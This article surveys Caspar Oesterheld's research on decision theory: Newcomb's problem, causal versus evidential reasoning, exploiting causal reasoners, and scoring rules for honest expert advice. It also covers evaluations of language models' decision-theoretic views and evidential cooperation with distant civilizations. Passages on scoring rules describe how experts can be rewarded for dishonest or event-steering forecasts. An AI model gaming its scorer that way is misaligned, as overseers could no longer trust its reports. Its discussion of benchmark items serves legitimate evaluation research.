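# Caspar Oesterheld's work on decision theory and cooperation between AI systems

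## Oesterheld's career and the decision problems behind his work

Caspar Oesterheld is a researcher in decision theory, game theory and AI safety. Decision theory is the study of what a rational agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Game theory extends this to several agents whose results depend on one another's choices. He is best known for proposing evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) and safe Pareto improvements. ECL is the idea that an agent can have reason to cooperate with distant agents it cannot affect, because its own choice is evidence about theirs. Safe Pareto improvements, which he developed with the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, are changes to how representatives such as AI systems play a game that leave none of the people they represent worse off, however the game would otherwise have gone. He also works on program equilibrium, the theory of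 games between computer programs that can read each other's code. This work builds on a few short puzzles about choice, including one that philosophers have disagreed about since 1969.

### Career

Oesterheld became interested in AI as a teenager, through a linear algebra course at the University of Hamburg that opened with the axioms of set theory. He realized that a program could in principle find every theorem that follows from them, and he thought making such a program fast was a better use of time than proving theorems one by one. In late 2009 or early 2010, aged 15, he decided that superhuman AI was the most important thing he could work on, and he later chose a computer science degree for that reason. The writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the dangers of advanced AI, turned his interest toward AI safety.

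His first papers were on machine ethics. A 2016 article in the journal *Synthese* formalized preference utilitarianism, the view that one should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. The article used Bayesian inference to find agents and their preferences inside a simple model of physics. Another paper proposed backup utility functions, secondary goals for an AI to fall back on if its primary ones fail.

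He worked at the Foundational Research Institute, later the Center on Long-Term Risk, which aims to prevent suffering on a very large scale. He then did a doctorate under Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon University, where he also helped run Conitzer's research group, the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, as assistant director. According to *Caspar Oesterheld*, a profile by the AI safety mentoring program MATS, he is now at Redwood Research. He works there, often with Anthropic, on conceptual reasoning, which means reasoning about questions whose answers nobody can check and which can only be approached through argument. The Conceptual Reasoning Index, which measures how well AI models do this, is part of this work. MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)* shows that decision theory is still among the subjects he wants models to reason about well. He has argued for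 many of his own views on decision theory on his blog, *The Universe from an Intentional Stance*.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. Oesterheld and Conitzer give its usual form in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021). A being offers you a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. The being has already predicted your choice, with uncanny accuracy, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that you would take only that box.

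| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Your choice has no effect on what is already in the box, so a CDT calculation uses the same probability *p* that the box is full for both options. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 × *p* in expectation. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so under CDT you should take both.

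Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that, taken as evidence, gives the best expected outcome. Here, your choice is strong evidence about whether the box contains the million. Suppose the being is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. If you take one box, the million is there with probability 0.99, so you can expect $990,000. If you take both, it is there with probability 0.01, so you can expect $10,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Under EDT, you should therefore take one box, and the same is true for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

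CDT and EDT disagree because they put different probabilities into the same sum. CDT uses the probability that the box is full, and EDT uses the probability that it is full *given* your choice.

### The prisoner's dilemma

A similar split appears in the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known puzzle of game theory. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a version of it a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Oesterheld prefers to use small sums of money instead of prison sentences. In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, he describes two strangers who each choose between raising their own payoff by 1 and raising the other player's by 3. Each cares only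 about their own total. Giving the 3 is cooperating, and keeping the 1 is defecting.

| Your payoff, the other player's payoff | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| You defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

You gain 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A player who switched to cooperating alone would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, because either player could go from 3 to 4 by defecting. But moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. Both players would gain 2. Moving from "4, 0" to "3, 3" would raise the total but would not be a Pareto improvement, since one player would lose by it.

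If the other player reasons much as you do and makes the same choice as you with probability *q*, CDT still recommends defecting, because your choice does not cause theirs. Under EDT, the expected payoff is 3*q* for cooperating and 1 + 3(1 − *q*) for defecting, so cooperating is better when *q* is above two-thirds. This threshold is much higher than in Newcomb's problem, because the prize for matching is only three times the sure gain rather than a thousand times. A vague resemblance between two people may well not be enough to reach it.

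Oesterheld thinks that one should cooperate with an exact copy of oneself. He grants that the idea is awkward to apply to people, because it is unclear whether even a brother who grew up in the same house is similar enough. He told Filan that this doubt mostly goes away with software, because running several copies of one program is routine.

### What people choose

Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, a colleague at the Foundational Research Institute, collected all the polls on Newcomb's problem that they could find. Professional philosophers, especially specialists in decision theory, favored two boxes by a substantial but not overwhelming majority. Most other groups were more evenly split and leaned toward one box, and the polls with the most respondents were the closest to even. A very large majority of readers of LessWrong, a web forum on rationality and AI, favored one box.

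The PhilPapers surveys, which poll academic philosophers, put numbers on the professional side. In 2009, 19 of 31 respondents in one group of faculty accepted two-boxing or leaned toward it, while 7 accepted one-boxing outright. The 2020 edition, which came after Oesterheld and Treutlein's collection, shows the same gap between specialists and their colleagues:

| 2020 PhilPapers survey | Respondents | One box | Two boxes |
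|---|---|---|---|
| All philosophers in the target group | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| Decision theorists in the target group | 48 | 21% | 73% |

The split is different outside the profession. A LessWrong post, *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, reports that philosophy undergraduates start out about evenly divided between one-boxing and two-boxing, though 142 of the 217 polled chose neither. Theists favored one-boxing, while atheists favored two-boxing. LessWrong readers favored one-boxing by about 9 to 1.

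The same post notes that philosophical training goes with a shift toward two-boxing, while almost everything about the problem on LessWrong argued for one-boxing or took it for granted. Each community's view, including the specialists' verdict, may therefore partly reflect what its members have read. Two-boxers also need not hope to outwit the predictor. James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, understands the problem much as one-boxers do, and even agrees that a causal decision theorist would want to become a one-boxer if given the chance beforehand.

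### The smoking lesion and the tickle defense

Highly accurate predictors are rare, so philosophers looked for everyday cases with the same structure as Newcomb's problem, and the medical ones seemed to be strong objections to EDT. Wolfgang Schwarz describes the most famous one in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, in which you must decide whether to smoke. You are convinced that smoking and lung cancer are correlated only because a gene variant causes both, by separate mechanisms. You would enjoy smoking a little, but you care far more about avoiding cancer.

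Most people feel that you may as well smoke, since abstaining will not remove the gene. An example with invented numbers shows why EDT looks bad here. Smoking has a utility of 1 and cancer −100. Everyone with the gene gets cancer, and no one else does. The gene is present in 80% of smokers and 20% of abstainers. EDT then values smoking at 1 − 80 = −79 and abstaining at −20, so it recommends abstaining, which would be good news about whether you have the gene. CDT holds the probability of the gene fixed, so it values smoking 1 higher than abstaining and recommends smoking.

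The tickle defense, which philosophers associate with Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey, denies that EDT has this implication. The gene presumably makes people smoke by giving them a craving (the "tickle"), which a reflective agent notices before deciding. Once the agent knows about the craving, the choice provides no further evidence about the gene. Suppose that 70% of people with a craving like yours carry the gene, whether or not they smoke. EDT then values smoking at 1 − 70 = −69 and abstaining at −70, so it recommends smoking, as CDT does.

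How far this works depends on how well agents know themselves. If the gene also weakens willpower at the last moment, in a way that introspection misses, then smoking is still further evidence of having the gene. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, notes that several philosophers have judged such attempts to reconcile evidential and causal decision theory a failure. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, offers a limited defense by describing processes of deliberation in which the agent's growing knowledge of its own beliefs and desires breaks the correlation. Khan extends that framework to unstable problems, where leaning toward either option gives the agent a reason to prefer the other, and shows that the framework yields no settled answer under a plausible account of the tickle.

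If introspection removed every correlation between acts and hidden facts, EDT would also recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which is a difficulty for anyone who likes EDT because it one-boxes. Whether introspection removes the correlation there depends largely on how the predictor works. A predictor that only scanned your inclinations this morning is like the gene, and once you know your inclinations, your choice tells you little more. The correlation is harder to explain away if the predictor ran a copy of you through the entire deliberation, because its forecast then depends on your conclusion, which you don't know until you reach it. Correlations between agents that reason alike, the kind that matters for ECL, look more like this second case. Some evidentialists go further and say that one should abstain even in the medical cases.

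### Why winnings do not settle the matter

One-boxers tend to end up richer, but whether that makes one-boxing rational is disputed. *Riches and Rationality*, a paper in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, presents the dispute as a dialogue. Erica, who took one box, asks Chloe, who took both, why she isn't rich if she is so smart. Chloe answers that the comparison is unfair because Erica had more money in front of her. Erica would have been $1,000 richer still had she taken both boxes.

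Oesterheld thinks there is no neutral way to judge this exchange. In a post on his blog, *Decision Theory and the Irrelevance of Impossible Outcomes*, Oesterheld (2017) observed that Newcomb's problem seems fundamental and its solution obvious to both sides, yet they disagree about it. He has also argued that there is no agreed metric for which theory does better even in a single problem, and that finding one is probably as hard as finding the right decision theory, because plausible metrics correspond to plausible theories. For example, scoring people by the average winnings of those who chose as they did amounts to using EDT's formula, while scoring them by what they would have won by choosing differently with the boxes as they were amounts to using CDT's.

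In a variation on the puzzle, a miserly predictor lets every two-boxer play but only 0.01% of one-boxers. Among those who get to play, one-boxers leave with about $1,000,000 and two-boxers with about $1,000. If the average includes people who never receive an offer, one-boxers make about $100 and two-boxers still make about $1,000. Deciding which average determines who is richer requires a view about whether to reason from before the offer or after it.

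Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that no decision theory can earn the most on every possible problem, since for any theory there is a problem that rewards agents simply for using a different one. Filan gives the example of somebody who works out which decision theory you follow and punches you if it is the wrong one. Most people would call that unfair. Oesterheld thinks that in a fair problem, payoffs must at least depend on how an agent behaves and not on the theory behind the behavior. He doesn't think this condition is enough, and there is no accepted definition of a fair problem.

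The argument is persuasive against ranking decision theories by their winnings in Newcomb's problem, but some comparisons are still useful. Oesterheld and Conitzer prefer the narrower test of whether a theory ever leads an agent to lose money voluntarily when it could have walked away and lost nothing. Such a loss is harder for a theory's defender to dismiss than a smaller prize.

### Functional and updateless decision theory

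In a blog post, *A comprehensive list of decision theories*, Oesterheld (2017) tried to catalog the alternatives to CDT and EDT, including obscure and unpublished ones. Two have a large following among AI safety researchers. Under functional decision theory, an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside a predictor's model. Under updateless decision theory, an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it learned anything about its situation.

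Both recommend one-boxing, and their supporters often appeal to results. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz, a critic, says that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who proposed the functional theory, want to judge a pattern of behavior by how good it is for the agent. They apply this standard even when both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. People who would leave the $1,000 behind in that situation mostly end up rich, but Schwarz thinks they are irrational because taking both boxes guarantees $1,000 more. Erica and Chloe have the same disagreement, and Oesterheld's point about metrics applies equally here.

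Oesterheld has a different reservation about these theories. In a 2023 interview, Filan asked him whether safe Pareto improvements were just a roundabout way to reach functional decision theory. Oesterheld allowed that they might be. The theories aim to make advance commitments unnecessary, and an ideal agent following one would perhaps already act as though it had made all the useful commitments. But he considers both theories "not fully specified," especially when several agents interact. "Do whatever you would have wanted to commit to" is clear advice when there is one best commitment. But two agents dividing a sum of money would each like to have committed to demanding most of it, and if both act as though they had, they may end up with nothing.

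## The case against causal decision theory, and which theory a machine follows

Oesterheld and Conitzer argue against causal decision theory because it can lead an agent to give up money it could have kept.

### The seller with two boxes

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer scenario, a seller has two boxes, B1 and B2, priced at $1 each. You may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday she predicted what you would do and put $3 in each box she predicted you would not buy. You both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. You have no coin or other source of randomness that she can't foresee.

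If you buy a box, there is a 75% chance that she predicted your choice and left that box empty. The box therefore holds 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, and you lose an average of 25 cents by buying it, so under EDT you don't buy.

CDT uses the probability that each box is full before you take your own choice into account. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be your probabilities that she predicted you would buy B1 or B2, and *p*₀ your probability that she predicted you would buy nothing. B1 is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and B2 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, these two sums total 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is one-half or more. Under CDT, that box is worth at least $1.50, and buying it brings an expected profit of at least 50 cents.

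Suppose you think it 60% likely that she expected you to buy B1 and 40% likely that she expected B2. B1 then looks worth $1.20 and B2 $1.80, so CDT recommends buying B2. Once you have bought it, your choice is evidence about what she predicted, and even under CDT the box is now worth only 75 cents.

A second version turns the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. You know that you will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy a box, and on Monday CDT treats that purchase like any other future event, with an expected result of −$0.25. Paying 20 cents looks better, so you pay, although you could have lost nothing by refusing both offers. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. The guarantee matters because CDT and EDT disagree about how to calculate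 expectations, so a defender of CDT might dismiss a loss that is only expected.

Defenders can also say that a theory may acceptably give different advice at different times. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines you, CDT recommends paying to commit yourself to taking only one box, and afterwards it recommends taking both. If both boxes are transparent, EDT similarly reverses its advice once you have seen what is in them. But CDT's advice changes after your choice stops influencing the contents of the box, and EDT's changes after your choice stops being evidence about them, whereas nothing like that happens between Monday and Tuesday.

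### Replies on behalf of CDT

The seller needs very little accuracy to run the scheme, which counters the most direct objection, that nobody could predict a competent causal reasoner well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 instead of $3 in the boxes. A causal reasoner still values at least one box at $1.05 or more, while the box they buy holds about 95 cents on average. People are at least this predictable in similar games. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors bot that had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

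Tossing a coin to choose between the boxes would defeat the original scheme. If the seller can't predict the toss, each box is full half the time and you make 50 cents on average. But ordinary CDT never strictly prefers the coin. It allows a toss only when the two boxes look equally good, and an agent that breaks ties alphabetically also follows CDT and remains easy to exploit. The seller can also empty both boxes whenever she sees you randomize. Tossing a coin then causes you to lose, so CDT recommends picking a box outright.

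Other causal theorists also require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best by CDT's standards once you know you will make it. Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable, but no option in the Adversarial Offer is. If you know you will buy B1, B2 looks better, and vice versa. If you know you will buy nothing, both boxes are probably full and you should buy one. Choosing by an unpredictable coin toss would be ratifiable, unless the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss. A ratificationist can insist that even the decision to toss a coin must be unpredictable. But Oesterheld and Conitzer say that one might then as well deny that Newcomb-like problems (in which your choice is evidence about something it does not cause) are possible or relevant.

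One can instead have CDT choose a whole plan in advance. On Monday, the plan "buy nothing" beats "pay 20 cents," so this removes the Dutch book, but not the expected loss when there is only one decision. It also makes CDT's advice depend on irrelevant earlier decisions. Suppose you decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the predictor examines you on Friday, and you face Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On Thursday you would plan to take one box, so you take one box on Saturday. If you had no decision to make about the peppermint, you would not have formed a plan before the prediction, and you would take both boxes.

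The best reply is to give up precise probabilities. You consider one set of beliefs on which B1 is probably empty and another on which B2 is, and you judge each purchase by the less favorable set. You then buy nothing, and you can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT," but a two-boxer who makes this change is no longer orthodox and escapes it. Many decision theorists, however, would find this rule for choosing harder to accept than ordinary expected value.

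A causal theorist might also revise their beliefs about who is choosing. If the seller predicts your choice by simulating you, you may be the simulation, in which case your choice would determine what goes into the boxes. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines how far such beliefs can bring CDT into line with the best plan made in advance. In related work, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied *de se* choice, in which an agent cannot tell which of several identical moments it is in. They found that CDT and EDT can both agree with the best advance plan if each has a suitable rule for assigning probabilities to those moments.

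### Learning from past rewards

The argument from unpredictability is weakest for a deterministic program whose source code the seller can read. But programmers seldom write a decision theory into a program explicitly, so finding out which one a given design follows takes some work.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, considered a simple learner that faces a series of Newcomb-like problems and each time chooses the kind of act that high rewards have followed in similar problems, a pattern psychologists call the law of effect. Suppose it plays Newcomb's problem many times against a predictor that is right 99% of the time, and tries both options often. Its one-boxing rounds will average about $990,000 and its two-boxing rounds about $11,000, so it will learn to take one box. The average reward that has followed an act is an estimate of the expected reward *given*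 that act, which is what EDT maximizes.

Oesterheld calls the result trivial to prove but thinks it helps people understand EDT, since they are often surprised to hear the theory described as doing what has worked well. He also thinks it helps explain how simple decision-making methods used in AI behave in Newcomb-like problems. The result doesn't show that EDT is correct. A causal theorist will say that the learner mistakes correlation between its choices and outcomes for causation.

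An environment may respond to a learning algorithm's policy while that policy is still changing. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues including Oesterheld, studies algorithms that estimate each action's value from experience. It proves that such an algorithm can settle only on a ratifiable policy, so in some environments it never settles on the best one.

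### When an overseer keeps the score

Many AI systems learn from a score that a person or another program assigns. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, modeled this as an agent that cares only about its score and an overseer who scores each action by how much good she expects it to have done. The agent may use one decision theory to maximize its score and the overseer another to calculate it. Which theory governs the agent's behavior depends on what the overseer looks at when she assigns the score.

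In the first case, the agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time, and the overseer sees how much money the agent made. Her decision theory makes no difference because she has nothing left to estimate. The agent is in effect playing for the money, so a CDT agent takes both boxes and an EDT agent takes one.

Now suppose the money goes into a hidden investment and the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. If she calculates as EDT does, she scores one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000. The agent's action directly causes its score, so even a CDT agent takes one box. If she calculates as CDT does, she scores two-boxing 1,000 higher than one-boxing, and even an EDT agent takes both boxes.

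| | Overseer sees the money | Overseer sees only the action |
|---|---|---|
| CDT agent, EDT overseer | Two boxes | One box |
| EDT agent, CDT overseer | One box | Two boxes |

An overseer who believes in CDT agrees that, once the agent has acted, EDT's formula gives the most accurate estimate of how things went. But if she scores the agent by that formula, she trains it to behave in a way she considers irrational.

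An overseer who wants her own decision theory to determine what the agent does should therefore score its actions before she sees any results. Those scores will be less accurate, so the agent may learn more slowly. If she bases her scores on both the action and the results, she needs to make sure the agent's decision theory matches hers. Oesterheld's proof covers single decisions by an agent that already understands its situation, and he left open which theory existing learning algorithms follow.

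### Paying experts for honest advice

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied a related problem, in which a firm asks a better-informed expert which action to take and what will happen if it takes that action. The firm follows the recommendation, sees the result and pays the expert by a formula fixed in advance. It never learns what the other actions would have led to.

Good formulas for scoring ordinary forecasts have existed for decades. One is the Brier score, which gives a forecaster twice the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. Honesty maximizes the expected score when the forecaster has no influence on events, but an expert who also recommends the action does have influence. Suppose the firm can launch a product that will earn $0, $10 million, $20 million or $30 million with equal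 probability, or pursue a project that will certainly earn nothing. An honest forecast has an expected score of 2 × 0.25 − 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 for the launch and 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 for the worthless project. The expert therefore does best by recommending the worthless project and predicting with certainty that it will earn nothing.

Giving the expert a stake in the firm removes this temptation. With 1% of the profits, he expects $150,000 from the launch and nothing from the alternative. To learn his estimate as well, the firm can sell him shares at rising prices. Suppose each share pays $1 per $1 million of profit, and the first share costs $1, the second $2 and so on. The expert expects the launch to earn $15 million on average, so he values each share at $15 and stops buying after the fifteenth. The firm can infer his estimate from the number he buys. He pays $120 for shares worth $225 to him,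 a gain of $105. If he had recommended a project with an expected profit of $10 million, he would have gained only $45, so he still wants to give the best advice.

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that every formula that never rewards dishonesty amounts to giving or selling shares in this way. So the firm cannot give the expert a positive reason to be truthful about anything in his forecast except the expected value of the recommended action. It cannot reward him for revealing how risky the launch is, or the chance that it earns exactly $30 million, because any such reward would again favor actions that are easy to forecast. When there are several experts, in general none of them may bet against the firm, and the firm also cannot pay them in proportion to how much their reports change its mind, the way prediction markets do.

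The firm can avoid these limits by choosing partly at random. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues address the same problem, that only the forecast for the chosen action can be tested. They give every action some chance of being chosen and divide the score by that chance. The firm can then elicit full forecasts for all the actions, but it must sometimes take one it believes is bad, and the score for a forecast about an action with a 1% chance is multiplied by 100.

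Forecasts can also change events without any recommendation. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Rubi Hudson gives the example of inflation forecasts that alter what consumers do, and credits Oesterheld and colleagues with showing in 2023 that standard scoring formulas reward experts for pushing such events toward more predictable results. Hudson proposes making several experts compete for a fixed total reward, which removes their incentive to influence the decision. In 2020 work on minimum-regret contracts, Oesterheld and Conitzer asked how to pay experts when the principal doesn't know what information they could gather or what it would cost them. They found that paying experts a simple share of the outcome minimizes worst-case regret.

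### From auctions to bounded inductive rationality

If several experts disagree, the firm can auction the decision. Each expert names an action and bids for its proceeds. The highest bidder pays the bid, chooses the action and keeps what it earns. An expert who bids more than the action is worth loses money, so over many rounds those who exaggerate run out of funds.

Oesterheld, Conitzer and the AI safety researcher Abram Demski used this idea to describe a single agent in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Standard decision theory assumes that an agent knows every logical and mathematical consequence of its beliefs. No real agent does, and the assumption can produce contradictions when the environment contains a prediction of what the agent will do, as in the Adversarial Offer. In their theory, the bidders are hypotheses, small programs that each recommend an action and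 state the reward it should earn. The agent must keep testing every hypothesis that it can compute efficiently, and must follow those whose recommended actions earn the stated reward.

An agent that meets this standard comes to value a bet on a remote digit of π, which it can't calculate, much as it would value a fair lottery. Oesterheld and his coauthors also proved which outcomes such agents can end up with when they play games against one another. Many are possible, including cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, so the theory is more a constraint on how an agent learns than a prediction of what it will do.

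### Testing language models on decision theory

Researchers can study a language model's decision theory by asking it questions. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues released a dataset of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses the dataset to measure how similarly two models reason, and reproduces some of the questions. In one, which has a correct answer, Alice is about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and the model must say whether she should buy a sleep mask so that she can't see what is in them. In another, it must say whether two exact copies should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and the answer shows only the model's own view.

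The collection is now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it has 407 questions about capability and 130 about attitude, most of them written by Oesterheld. A second expert checked every answer. Random guessing gets 40% of the capability questions right, and a perfect reasoner should get nearly all of them.

The capability questions are part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which combines three benchmarks. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues published the index in August 2026 in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. They hope that AI will help people manage the risks it creates, and much of that work requires conceptual reasoning.

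| Benchmark | What a model does | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates the quality of arguments | 60% | About 85 |
| ACCoRD | Gives logically consistent probabilities and preferences | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench capabilities | Answers decision-theory questions | 20% | About 100 |

LMCA contains 1,461 arguments against 560 short position texts, on subjects such as philosophy and AI risk. Epoch AI describes its score as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. The ceiling is about 85 because the experts don't fully agree. ACCoRD checks, for example, that a model asked separately about "A" and "A and B" never rates the second as more probable. Its creators generated almost 14,000 such tests and use the 567 that they checked themselves.

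With these weights, the index's ceiling is about 91. On August 10, 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, give or take 2.1. Top scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024. DTBench already had little room for higher scores, since Anthropic's Fable 5 answered 98% of its capability questions correctly. Cooper and colleagues loosely expected LMCA scores to start to approach their ceiling about a year later.

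The index depends heavily on the judgment of a small team, and Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the LMCA arguments. Agreement was high where others rated the same arguments independently, but a model could still lose points for disagreeing with the team where the team is wrong. ACCoRD measures consistency, so a model can do well on it and still be badly mistaken.

### Skill and leaning

Models that know better what EDT recommends have also tended to agree with it more. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a LessWrong post, notes that in the 2024 study, models that scored better on the capability questions and on general benchmarks were also more likely to one-box. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's report about its Opus 4.7 model, describes a nearly linear relationship between skill and agreement with EDT. Anthropic now evaluates decision theory routinely enough that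 its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has a section on it.

Better reasoners may favor EDT because they discover that it is right, or because they have learned from more text by people who favor one-boxing. The correlation is consistent with both explanations.

"Agreement with EDT" is also a loose label, because EDT and functional decision theory give the same answer on most of the attitude questions. A high score mainly shows that a model rejects CDT. The commentary suggested that Opus 4.7 might depart from EDT because it was following something like functional decision theory. A member of the dataset's team replied that, excluding some questions that mix in other issues, there were 17 on which the model did not fully side with EDT, and the two theories agree on 13 of those. The suggestion therefore explains few of the departures. However, *Kimi likes causal decision theory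 more after RL* reports that when asked outright which theory is correct, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory 100 times out of 100.

That research note also shows that training can move a model the other way. The experimenters had the model Kimi K2.6 play prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected, while a lone defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. The experimenters sampled 16 answers at a time, scored each against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. If 10 of the 16 cooperate, a cooperator averages 0.2 and a defector about 1.33, so training favors defection, even though the group would do better if all cooperated than if all defected.

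After 70 steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory. On the attitude questions, 24 answers switched from EDT to CDT and 2 switched the other way. This is compatible with Oesterheld's result that repeating what has worked leads to EDT, because his learner compares rounds in which the predictor had responded to different choices. Kimi's training compares different choices against nearly the same set of opponents, which is close to the comparison used in CDT. The experimenters chose a setup that would show the effect with little compute, and they don't know how strong it would be in the training of commercial models.

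## Cooperating with distant civilizations through correlated decisions

Oesterheld's best-known use of correlated decisions concerns civilizations so far away that nothing we do can affect them. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), he argued that we should take the values of some of their inhabitants into account, because if we do, they are more likely to do the same for us. He called this multiverse-wide superrationality, and researchers now call it evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

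### The argument

The argument starts from a game that Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, described in 1983. In Oesterheld's version, you and 19 other people receive the same letter, which says that all 20 of you think alike about strange decision problems. You may answer C, which gives each of the other players $2, or D, which gives you $5. The players can't consult each other, and each cares only about their own money. D earns you $5 more than C whatever the others do, but each player gets $38 if everyone answers C and only $5 if everyone answers D. Since the players think alike, your answering C is evidence that the others will too. Hofstadter called cooperating for this reason superrationality.

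Oesterheld thinks superrationality seldom matters on Earth, where we usually have better evidence about other people than our own choices provide. To extend it to distant civilizations, he needs four premises:

- The universe is vast, or one of many, and contains a great many agents we can't observe or affect.
- Some of them reason about such choices much as we do but value different things.
- EDT is correct, or some other theory that recommends cooperating with similar reasoners.
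- We and they care about what happens in distant places.

In *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, a summary of this form of cooperation for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Lukas Gloor notes that an infinite multiverse is among the most popular hypotheses in cosmology. For such cooperation to work, some of those who reason like us must also want different things, because otherwise there would be nothing to trade. Gloor points out that people who agree about decision theory often disagree strongly about values, and vice versa.

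CDT does not support the third premise. If someone is going to copy you tonight, CDT recommends committing today to cooperate with the copies, because the commitment will cause them to cooperate. But distant civilizations are not copies of your future self, so no commitment you make now can cause them to do anything.

Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and little suffering remains where you live. You can reduce it a bit more, which is worth 1 to you, or help create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to distant agents who value such things. One of these agents lives in a world with plenty of art and a lot of suffering that she could easily relieve. If she reasons as you do, your decision to promote what she values is evidence that she will promote what you value.

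### Why no one needs to make contact

To cooperate, two agents in distant civilizations don't have to find each other or check what the other did. If their decisions are correlated, each agent's choice is evidence about the other's, even if neither ever learns what the other chose.

Cooperation can benefit you even if the agent you help can't help you. Suppose A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A. If all three reason alike, A's decision to help B is evidence that C will help A. Gloor therefore recommends promoting whichever values you can promote most.

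A player called Dennis might try to get around this with the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis." But he would exempt himself because he profits from it, and every other player has the same reason, so if he does it, he should expect Dana to do the same.

ECL resembles acausal trade, in which two parties predict or simulate each other and each helps only if the other would. Gloor distinguishes ECL from acausal trade because ECL requires no simulation. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, sees no principled distinction, because to judge what a similar but not identical agent will do, you have to think through its decision while it tries to think through yours.

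### How strong the correlation must be

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, you either keep 1 or give the other player 3. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability *p* if you defect and *p* + *d* if you cooperate. Under EDT, the expected value of defecting is 1 + 3*p* and that of cooperating is 3(*p* + *d*), so EDT recommends cooperating when *d* > 1/3. Few strangers are similar enough to you for their decisions to be correlated this strongly with yours.

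Large numbers seem to solve this problem, but it depends on how the benefits spread. Suppose there are *N* other agents:

| What cooperating does | EDT cooperates when |
|---|---|
| Gives 3 to every other agent | 3*Nd* > 1 |
| Divides 3 equally among the other agents | 3*d* > 1 |

If there are a million others and each cooperator gives 3 to every other participant, a *d* of one in three million is enough to justify cooperating. If each cooperator instead splits a total of 3 among everyone, the number of participants doesn't matter. A *d* of 1% then means 10,000 more cooperators, but together they give you only 0.03.

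Oesterheld replied to the worry that the correlations are weak by pointing to the large number of agents. If your cooperation makes each of a billion agents 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, you can expect 10 million more cooperators. He added that this isn't a bet on a remote possibility. If each ball in a box of a million has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being blue, you can be almost certain that the box contains many blue balls.

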